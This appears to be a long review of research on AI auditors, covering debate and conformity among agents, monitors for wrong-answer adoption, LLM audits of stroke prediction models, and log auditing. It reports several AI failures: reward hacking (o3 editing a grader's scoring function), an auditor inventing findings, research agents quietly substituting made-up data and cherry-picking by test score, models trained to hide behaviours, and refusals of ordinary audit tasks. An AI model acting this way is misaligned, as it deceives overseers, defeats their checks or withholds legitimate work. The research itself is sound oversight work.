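Finding this out by looking through hundreds of images would have taken much longer. But Deepchecks produced all the numbers, and the case does not show how much the agents added to them. The agents' diagnosis also mentions leakage, which the printed evidence does not support. Labels missing from the training set make a test unrepresentative, but they do not give the model information it should not have. Seydou and Sharma plan to compare DeepFix with simpler methods and to measure what each part contributes.

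Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind for a different two-agent system in *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*. The first agent summarises which groups of patients fare worse with early-onset colorectal cancer, and the second uses this summary to recommend fairness measures. The researchers ran both roles as a plain language model, as agents without access to literature, and as agents that could search it. They scored the answers by their similarity in meaning to a statement written by experts.

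With the largest model, the first role had a similarity score of 0.788 as a plain model, 0.792 as an agent and 0.830 as an agent that could search 39 articles. The second role scored 0.713, 0.729 and 0.733. The clearest gain came from new information rather than the agent set-up. But similarity is a weak measure of quality, because a wrong recommendation that uses the right vocabulary can score well. All the versions kept both roles, so the study does not show whether two agents did better than one.

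### How many opinions does a group contain?

If several agents examine the same evidence, the value of their agreement depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent opinions. For k agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When the agents' errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and n equals k. When the agents are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n is 1, no matter how many agents there are.

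*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between nine models from seven developers used as judges. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding judges cannot raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

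These judges came from different developers, so using different models does not by itself make errors independent. Using a different model for the second review can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

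Part of this gain may come from a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces that allowed the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair. A program compared each review with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews behind the main result were in English.

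### Does discussion correct mistakes?

Theory gives no general answer, because the result depends on how agents use one another's messages. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that shift their beliefs according to how many of their peers gave each answer. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer does not change between rounds. If it starts at 60%, a discussion may raise or lower it, but the average over many discussions stays at 60%. Any gain over a single agent then comes from voting, which doesn't require discussion.

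*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with another theorem, which gives conditions under which discussion beats a vote because the peers' answers carry information about the problem. *When Debate Helps* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. Discussion helps if at least a minority of agents propose the correct answer and a later step can verify it by doing more than counting how many agents support it.

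Experiments mostly fit the less optimistic theory. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, gave questions to groups of three copies of the same small model. In some groups, the copies read one another's answers between rounds, while in others each copy reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds. This separates the effect of communication from that of extra thinking time. Three rounds of discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers for two of the three models tested, and by less for the third. Discussion also increased the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with solitary reflection.

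On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, three copies that debated were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent opinions after twelve rounds, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 for three copies that reflected alone.

Discussion makes agreement less informative. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer medical exam questions, read a joint report on their analyses and answer again. On the English-language questions, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time when the agents had also started unanimous, but only 58% to 63% of the time when they had started with a two-to-one split. Someone who sees only the final answers cannot tell these cases apart. When one agent was right and the other two shared a wrong answer, the lone agent gave way to them in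 59% to 72% of cases.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in four other models. Agreement among peers led them away from correct answers much more easily than it corrected wrong ones.

These studies used exam-style questions, but *POIROT* (2026) reports a similar effect in a task closer to auditing, in which a group of agents must work out which of them caused a failure. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on average when each agent first assessed its own work in private, but fell by 12.9 points when the agents then shared these assessments. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording what each agent thinks before it reads the others' answers, and using those first answers to decide which cases a person should review.

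### How a wrong answer spreads

*Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026) directly studies how a wrong answer spreads between agents. One agent answers a medical question twice, once alone and once after reading its peers' answers. The researchers script the peers to give a particular wrong answer, and they count an adoption when the agent switches to it. All the agents were Gemini 2.5 Flash or its smaller version, Flash-Lite. Some of the researchers had also worked on ShortKit-ML.

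When a single peer gave an arbitrary wrong answer, the agent adopted it in none of 20 cases. When two peers gave the same wrong answer without offering any arguments, the agent adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, and in 12 of those 15 its own answer had been correct.

Even a single peer can mislead an agent. On a set of harder questions, one peer that supported its wrong answer with details from the patient's case persuaded the agent 73% of the time, and two such peers did so 85% of the time. Agents also adopted confident wrong answers more often than hedged ones (42% versus 14%). Asking for a critical review lowered adoption of wrong answers on hard questions from 64% to 12%, and a warning that peers might be wrong lowered it to 37%.

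The effect was stronger for X-rays. On 35 images from the NIH collection, the agent gave the wrong reading in 40% to 46% of cases when working alone, and in at least 97% after two supposed radiologists agreed on that reading. The images came from only ten patients, so these percentages are less certain than the number of images suggests.

### Three ways to watch the group

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues compared three overseers for detecting such adoptions. The gate raises an alarm whenever the agents agree. The judge is a model from the same family that reads the transcript of the discussion. The referee asks the agent the original question again in private, without the transcript, and raises an alarm if the agent sided with its peers in the discussion but now gives a different answer.

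The table counts real adoptions as the positive cases.

| Data | Overseer | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Gate | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical exam questions | Judge | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Medical exam questions | Referee | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| NIH X-rays | Gate | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| NIH X-rays | Judge | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| NIH X-rays | Referee | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
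| MIMIC-CXR X-rays | Gate | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays | Referee | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

The gate was useless on the exam questions because the two scripted peers always agreed, so it flagged every case. The judge performed best there, catching 14 of the 15 adoptions with no false alarms. On X-rays, it flagged exactly the same cases as the gate. Its prompt contained the transcript but not the image, so it could not check whether the peers were right. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues did not test a judge that could see the X-ray, so the result does not show that judges in general fail on images.

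The researchers warn that the referee's perfect recall on text results from the test's design. They chose each of the peers' wrong answers to differ from the one the agent had given alone. An agent therefore adopts an answer when it gives the peers' answer in the group and a different one alone, and the referee raises its alarm under the same condition. It could not miss an adoption or raise a false alarm in these cases.

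To measure false alarms, the team added cases in which both peers gave the correct answer and counted any alarm in them as false. The referee raised seven, all when the agent had answered correctly in the group but differently in private, so its peers had probably helped it. The referee can detect that the group changed an answer, but not whether the change was an improvement.

The X-ray results are a fairer test because the researchers chose the wrong reading based on the diagnosis, not on the agent's earlier answer. On the NIH images, the referee caught 15 of the 19 cases in which the agent adopted the wrong reading and raised two false alarms in the other 16. The MIMIC-CXR figures in the table cover only the 91 images that the agent read correctly on its own. On all 417 images, the referee's precision fell to 0.48 and its recall to 0.64.

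The MIMIC-CXR results were also hard to reproduce. When the team repeated the experiment, the outcome differed in about half of the 417 cases. They attribute this to a change in the software that drew small text marks on the images, and consider the results reproducible only with one fixed version of that software.

### What the private question adds

Suppose a transcript shows an agent agreeing with two peers that an X-ray is normal. The agent might have called the image normal anyway, or it might have given up a correct diagnosis because the others disagreed. Both cases can produce the same transcript, so an auditor can't tell them apart by reading it. The auditor can instead ask the agent again without the peers' answers and check whether its answer changes, just as painting over a calibration patch tests whether a skin-cancer classifier relies on the patch. This takes one extra query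 and doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer.

An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it changed its answer. Batra and colleagues studied cases in which agents would change their answer after reading their peers' responses. When made to answer immediately, before writing any reasoning, the agents already gave the new answer in 49% to 65% of these cases, depending on the model. Much of the reasoning they normally write may therefore justify a decision they have already made.

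No one has tried the referee on agents that audit models, but the procedure would be easy to adapt. In ModelAuditor's published debates, each agent starts with its own list, so a program could store these lists and show the user which items disappeared during the discussion.

Questioning an agent privately cannot reveal a mistake it would also make alone. In the X-ray experiment, when the agent misread an image both alone and in the group, the referee had nothing to detect. Two copies of a model that both overlook a scanner mark will also agree in private. Only a test on the images or on the audited model can show that they are wrong.

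## How many planted flaws does a language-model auditor find, and how many false alarms does it raise?

Agents can agree on a wrong finding. To measure an auditor's accuracy, researchers plant flaws in models, as Li and colleagues did with image models, and compare the auditor's findings with the planted flaws. The test must also include models without a planted flaw, because an auditor that reported every conceivable fault would find all the planted ones.

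Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested a language-model auditor on models trained on data from real stroke patients, some with a planted flaw and some without. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but it also listed problems in nearly every model without one.

### Eight clean models and 24 flawed copies

The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang trained their models on the 11,749 patients who joined up to March 1995 and tested them on the 7,686 who joined later. Each model receives 25 facts recorded when the patient entered the trial, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. It predicts either death within six months, or death or dependency at six months.

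For each of these two outcomes, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) and an explainable boosting machine (which adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs). The eight models had almost the same AUROC on the later patients, between 0.789 and 0.794.

The models express risk as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds turns a risk of 50% into 73%, and subtracting 1 turns it into 27%. Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each model f by adding a function δ to its output:

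f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

- **Underestimated subgroup:** δ = −1 for patients who meet two or three randomly drawn conditions. One neural network, for example, underestimates the risk for women with a severe type of stroke. The subgroups held 6% to 13% of the training patients.
- **Reversed risk factor:** δ(x) = −2(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with one established risk factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy". If drowsiness raised a patient's log-odds by 1, δ is −2, and drowsiness now lowers them by 1.
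- **Implausible step:** δ = +1 or −1 for everyone above a cut-off in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. One copy adds 1 for every patient over 69.

### How the audit worked

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. It had only query access to the audited models and could not use the internet. It wrote short Python programs that sent records of invented patients to the audited model and returned the log-odds. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions, for a total of 96 audits. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 tool calls.

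When Liu and Yang reviewed the tool before the first audit, they noticed that its error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaw. This could have revealed the answer to the auditor, so they removed the information. After the audits, a program searched all 1,219 calls for attempts to look inside the tool or the model and found none.

Astra was not told that some models contained planted flaws. Its instructions were to explain what each model computes, list the model's problems, and list any relationships a doctor would not expect. Each answer had to end in a fixed, machine-readable format.

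Liu and Yang also set the scoring rules before the first audit. A subgroup counted as found if the patients in both the reported and planted groups made up at least half of all patients in either group, and Astra reported a shift of −0.5 or lower. For a reversal, Astra had to name the risk factor. For a step, it had to name the input and the direction, and locate the cut-off to within 10% of the input's range.

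### What Astra found

Astra found the planted subgroups and steps in every audit, and the reversals in 21 of 24 audits. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the 72 audits count as only 24 independent ones under the formula for correlated opinions in the previous section. The 95% confidence interval around the 96% success rate is therefore 80% to 99%.

All three misses were in the same logistic regression, where Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). This was the smallest planted reversal, with an original effect averaging 0.29 log-odds, compared with at least 0.44 for the others.

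Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. Its lists in these audits had a median of four problems.

Astra also had to write a formula that imitates the audited model. On average, its formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for simpler formulas that the researchers fitted by a standard method. Astra's formulas were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42, which is too long for a doctor to read at a glance. Their accuracy suggests that Astra had measured the models' overall behaviour well.

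An ordinary program did at least as well at finding the flaws. Liu and Yang wrote a script that queries the model to search for unusual subgroups, reversed risk factors and large steps, and it found all 24 planted flaws. None of its 45 reports failed the later check, which was almost certain in advance because the script measures problems the same way as the check and its thresholds are at least as strict. Liu and Yang also knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, and they gave the script a list of risk factors whose direction doctors agree on. Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself and design its own search. A script is still the obvious choice for a hospital that knows which flaws it is worried about.

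### Most of the reported problems failed a check

The 96 audits produced 1,132 reports of problems, far more than the number of planted flaws. A program checked the reports by querying the audited models, without using any patient outcomes. A report of a step in the predictions passed if the model's average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 log-odds at the reported place, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 56%. A report about a subgroup passed if the subgroup's predictions differed by at least 0.25 from what the patients' other characteristics implied. A report that a risk factor works in the wrong direction passed if the factor's average effect in the model was negative. Any report that matched the planted flaw also passed.

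The program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 655 of them (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected about 10% to fail. They sorted the failures into three groups, using thresholds they chose after seeing the results.

| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Present but small | Present for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
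| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports describe real but small effects in the model. Nearly all of these are steps in the predictions of gradient-boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, which are stepped by construction. The median step was 0.15 in log-odds, which raises a risk of 50% to 54%, and one in eight was below 0.05. Astra measured these steps correctly, but few doctors would call them faults.

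Another 79 reports were true for at least 5% of the training patients, though not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, did not match anything the program could find in the model. Some may hold only for the invented patients that Astra tested.

The reliability of the reports depended heavily on the kind of claim. The program could not find 9% of the reported steps, 33% of the reported subgroups and 55% of the reported wrong directions. At least 21 of the 22 direction claims that passed were planted reversals. Direction claims were the most likely to be wrong, though a doctor would probably take one more seriously than a claim about a small step in age.

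The false-alarm rate is therefore 60% if a report has to describe a sizeable average effect, and 15% if it only has to describe something present in the model. Neither figure measures how many reports matter to patients, because a step of 0.3 would pass the check and could still be harmless.

### What Astra reported in clean models

Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, although the prompt allowed an empty list. These lists were also longer than those for flawed models, averaging 17.3 problems against 10.0. Across clean and flawed versions, Astra listed an average of 1.5 problems per audit for logistic regressions, 4.1 for neural networks, 19.0 for gradient-boosted trees and 22.5 for explainable boosting machines.

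The first problem on the list passed the check in only six of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 the program could not find that problem in the model. Astra usually ranked a planted flaw first, but it also listed at least one problem for most clean models, so a user cannot tell from the ranking alone whether a model is flawed.

"Clean" here means only that nobody planted a flaw. Training on real patients' data can leave genuine defects, and some of the reports that passed may describe them. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *When Auditors Fabricate*, where they planted errors in academic papers. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reported six errors in one paper, none of them planted, and the team did not establish whether the six were real. They cite earlier work on inconsistencies in technical documents, in which reviewers judged that most of the unplanted errors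 flagged by models were real.

### Why does an auditor report so much?

Astra had raised far fewer false alarms in an earlier experiment. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave it neural networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. With a tool for running calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. In a separate test, the researchers lowered the number of recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as if some deaths at home had gone unregistered. Astra found the affected group in all six audits of the resulting network and raised one false alarm in six audits of an unbiased version.

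Simulated data are simpler than real data, which probably explains part of the difference, but the studies also counted false alarms differently. In the simulated networks without a planted relationship, Astra still listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run, most of them real irregularities of about 0.3 to 0.5 log-odds. These did not count as false alarms because the main rule covered only the places where a relationship could have been planted and required an effect of at least 0.5 there. If the stroke study had ignored every effect below 0.5, its lists would also have had far fewer false alarms.

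The instructions may also affect how many flaws an auditor reports. In the simulated experiment, Astra at first declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. The refusals stopped when Astra was given a longer instruction to choose the most defensible interpretation and not to return an empty answer merely because the evidence was incomplete. Liu and Yang used the same instruction in the stroke study, where it may have encouraged longer lists. It cannot fully explain the stroke results, however, because six simulated audits with the same instruction produced only one false alarm.

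An auditor can also learn to raise false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other language models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for concerning findings, or for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming results or to state conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations worked better, but training also had to include models with no planted behaviour to keep false positives low. These results show why clean models belong in an auditor's training as well as in its tests, though they are not evidence of how OpenAI trained Astra.

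The most extreme false alarms came from an experiment by Parekh and colleagues, whose planted errors included misspellings, reversed claims and absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir". Gemini found 21 of 36 errors in the two smaller tests, but only 4 of 144 in the largest, which covered 48 papers. In that test it also reported absurd phrases that were not in the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", and gave page numbers for them. Parekh and colleagues attribute the drop to batch size, but each batch in the largest test held eight papers, only one more than a batch in which Gemini had found 71% of the errors. Gemini had to fetch the papers from the web and may instead have failed to open them, as the team acknowledges.

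A text search would have exposed these inventions, because none of the phrases occurs in any of the papers. A program can similarly check a claim about a prediction model by querying the model, but it needs a rule for how large an effect must be to support the claim.

### Do the unexpected relationships hold for new patients?

A correct description of a model can still be wrong about patients, because the model may have learned chance patterns in its training data. Liu and Yang tested this with the relationships Astra had listed as surprising. They merged the three audits of each clean model and excluded established risk factors, which left 601 relationships. They counted a relationship as holding if, after adjustment for all 25 inputs, it appeared in the later patients in the stated direction with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

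For comparison, they ran the same test on relationships from three other sources: a regression program that scanned the training data for strong candidates, the strongest interactions inside the models, and random pairs of inputs. They also repeated the comparison using only the relationships that had passed the same test on the training patients.

| Source | Held, as proposed | Held, after a check on the training data |
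|---|---|---|
| Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The first column overstates how well the regression scan did, because the scan supplied a shorter list of only its best candidates. After the check on the training data, Astra and the scan did about equally well. Many of Astra's relationships were repeats from different models. Without the repeats, 19 held, and the scan had also found 16 of those. Astra's reading of eight models therefore added three relationships that the scan, a routine statistical search, had missed, and these could be chance results given how many tests were run.

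Astra also estimated the probability that each relationship would hold in later patients. These estimates had a Brier score of 0.30, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Relationships that held tended to receive higher probabilities than those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.66, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

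### How far does the 96% carry over?

The planted flaws were large. Most changed the log-odds by 1 or more, and Astra missed the smallest reversal every time. In Parekh and colleagues' tests on small numbers of academic papers, Gemini also did worse on less conspicuous errors, finding 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 misspellings. These numbers are too small to establish the difference, but models found a much smaller share of real errors. In a test that Parekh and colleagues cite, on 83 published papers with errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors.

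Astra's prompt also described what kinds of problem to look for. It did not mention planted flaws, but it defined a problem as a subgroup, a wrong direction or an abrupt step, the same three kinds that Liu and Yang had planted. They acknowledge that their study cannot show what Astra would find without this guidance. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), a study of games in which auditors search models for hidden behaviour, reports that effective methods for auditing language models needed hints about what to look for. A general auditor would be most useful when nobody can give such hints, since a script can check for the faults that people already expect.

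The flaws were also artificial because Liu and Yang added them to the finished models' output, whereas a real shortcut develops during training and is usually hard to separate from sound evidence. A scanner mark that slightly influences every prediction would look different from a sudden step at age 69. The study covers only tables of 25 well-defined inputs, so it provides no evidence about images, where an auditor first has to work out what to vary.

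Unlike a stroke model, a language model may also respond differently to an auditor than to other users. Anthropic planted 14 behaviours across 56 language models and then trained the models not to disclose them. In one group of models, the share of test prompts that led to disclosure fell from about 51% to 2%. Rosu and Wang note that existing auditing systems largely fail on models trained this way.

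The stroke study involved one auditor and one famous dataset. Astra may have read about the trial, which could have helped it propose relationships but would have helped less in finding flaws that a program had placed at random. Other auditors may do worse. In the experiment with simulated patients, two other GPT-6 models found the underestimated group of women farmers but put its age limit at 70 instead of 65, and a third missed the group. Each had only one attempt.

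### What the rates mean when few models are flawed

In the stroke study, three quarters of the models had a planted flaw. Suppose a regulator instead asks Astra to audit 1,000 models, 50 (5%) of which have a flaw like the planted ones. If Astra catches 96% of the flawed models, it finds 48. If it also lists at least one problem for 21 in every 24 of the other 950, it flags about 831 of those too. Only about one in 18 of the models it flags would then have such a flaw.

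This calculation counts any listed problem as a flag, however small, so it gives the least favourable result. A flag defined this way is nearly useless, because only 5.5% of flagged models are flawed, compared with 5% of all models.

The regulator could reduce false alarms by having a program test only the first problem on each list against the model. In the study, the planted flaw came first in 68 of 72 audits, and every report that matched it passed the test. The first problem also passed in 6 of the 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. A more lenient program, which discarded a report only when it found no trace of the problem in the model, would leave reports in 10 of those 24.

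| What counts as a flag | Flawed models flagged, of 50 | Other models flagged, of 950 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed problem | 48 | 831 | 1 in 18 |
| First problem, unless the program finds no trace of it | 47 | 396 | 1 in 9 |
| First problem, if it passes the 0.25 check | 47 | 238 | 1 in 6 |

The strict check removes more than two thirds of the unwanted flags but also drops about one flawed model. People would still have to examine about 285 models, and how well they cope with long lists of alerts is a separate problem. The estimate is rough because the rate for clean models comes from 24 audits of only eight models. Checking every problem on the list would probably leave more clean models flagged, since some lists had 20 or more problems, any of which could pass the check. Raising the threshold above 0.25 should remove more unwanted flags but could miss smaller faults.

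The share of flags that are correct depends as much on how common flaws are as on the auditor. If half of the 1,000 models were flawed, the same strict check would produce about 472 correct flags and 125 false alarms. If only 5% were flawed, the auditor could flag no more than about 5% of the clean models for at least half of its flags to be correct.

### Auditing the logs of AI agents

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise misbehaviour in logs of what an agent wrote and did during a task. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and around 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability.

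In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass.

The logs came from MALT, a collection by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Human reviewers had confirmed that 1,676 logs contained misbehaviour and 1,014 did not. METR's best auditors had detected 80% to 90% of the cases of misbehaviour at the same false-positive rate. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to classify the logs. Astra had similarly declined many of its first audits.

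Astra could design an experiment on a stroke model, query it again and measure the effect, but a log auditor judges from a finished record whether an agent's actions were acceptable. The log auditor raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless log, whereas Liu and Yang counted individual reported problems. Because of these differences, we can't use the detection rates of 96% and 80% to rank the two methods.

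The share of an auditor's flags that are correct depends on how common misbehaviour is, and METR warns that its frequency in their collection does not indicate how common it is in practice. If 5% of 1,000 logs contained sandbagging, an auditor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 40 logs correctly and about 48 wrongly. If only 1% did, it would flag 8 correctly and about 50 wrongly. METR's sandbagging examples were often obvious, because researchers had instructed a model to sabotage its work and then edited the instruction out of its written reasoning. The detection rate could be lower for subtler cases.

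Hall and Thompson found that false alarms increased as they tried to catch every real problem, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for most of the language-model monitors it tested. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tried are unsuitable where users must catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

An estimate of this kind can correct for the errors. If a share q of all logs is flagged, and the detection and false-positive rates are 80% and 5%, the share p that contains misbehaviour is

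p = (q − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

If the auditor flags 8.75% of the logs, the estimated share containing misbehaviour, p, is 5%, even though more than half of the flags are wrong. The correction works only if the auditor's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same on the new logs as on the logs used to measure them. When misbehaviour is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to this assumption. If the true false-positive rate were 7% instead of 5%, only 2.4% of the logs would contain misbehaviour.

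## What evidence does a checker need, and which faults stay out of its sight?

A checker, whether a program, a language model or a person, cannot find a fault that leaves no trace in the material it examines, so a log auditor can judge only what the log contains. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) illustrates this with a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost. A language model acting as a judge read the answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it also received the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

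Kumar and colleagues state the condition formally. Let w be the full facts of a case, h(w) the part of them that reaches the checker, and a(y, w) whether an output y is acceptable given those facts. The checker has enough evidence only if

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y

In other words, two cases that look the same to the checker must deserve the same verdict. Suppose two teams submit identical papers, each reporting 90% accuracy. One team tested a single model, while the other tested twenty and reported the best. Anyone who reads only the papers has to treat the two alike. Over many such pairs, the reader flags flawed and sound papers equally often, so the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate and accuracy is

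(true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 = 50%

Even a more capable reader can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in a paper's text. Some faults do leave traces, such as the near-perfect results from only six people that led Varga's language models to flag possible leakage.

### What two automated research systems did

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry a research project from idea to finished paper without human help. They invented a task so that the underlying language models could not have read about it. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

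The researchers looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, picking flattering measures, and running several experiments but reporting the one with the best test score (post-hoc selection).

Each system had to choose four benchmarks from a list of 20 datasets whose difficulty the team had concealed. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty, but when the list included the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

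To detect leakage, the team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so a higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored slightly above this limit. Five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs also exceeded it, three of them with a score of 100%. These scores arose because the systems had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data they made up, not because they had trained on the test data. Their papers did not always disclose the replacement.

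The systems chose measures arbitrarily, but not to make their results look better. The team offered two equally valid measures, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Agent Laboratory used only the shape measure in all 20 runs whose instructions listed it first, even when the colour measure would have given a better score. The AI Scientist v2 often reported neither measure.

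The clearest fault was post-hoc selection. Both systems have an internal scoring step that receives the test results and decides which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment on the training and validation data had the worst test score. The table gives the share of 200 choices in each condition.

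| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory: original / reversed | The AI Scientist v2: original / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% / 43.5% | 82.0% / 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% / 10.0% | 0.0% / 49.0% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same experiments in both conditions. Using test scores to choose experiments is the selection leak that Roth measured, and an automated system can repeat the choice many more times.

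### Reading the paper, or the logs and code as well

Luo and colleagues then built an auditor from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model from 2025. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code added.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults found with logs and code | False-positive rate with logs and code |
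|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, which is close to the case of the two identical papers. It did best on benchmark choice, probably because a paper has to name its datasets.

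The poor result for leakage was partly due to the test's design. Leakage and flattering measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team inserted them by hand. They describe moving test data into the training set by changing the code and logs but not the paper, so a reader of the paper would have had little or nothing to find. The experiment therefore confirms that the evidence for leakage is in the code, but it does not measure how often real leakage is visible in a paper.

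Post-hoc selection remained the hardest fault to detect, even though the logs listed the competing experiments. The prompt may be part of the reason, because the printed version describes post-hoc selection but its final question is whether the paper involves data leakage.

Even with the logs and code, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only 5% of projects had a given fault, about one in eight flags would be correct. The auditor was told which fault to look for in each check. A stronger model might do better on the same files, but Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs. For instance, if a system deletes its failed runs, the logs of a cherry-picked result look like those of an honest one.

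### Comparing a report with the files behind it

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of audit to newer agents and to faults nobody had planted. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 research tasks and gave each task to eight combinations of language model and software, for a total of 800 runs. The agents received the open question but not the published answer.

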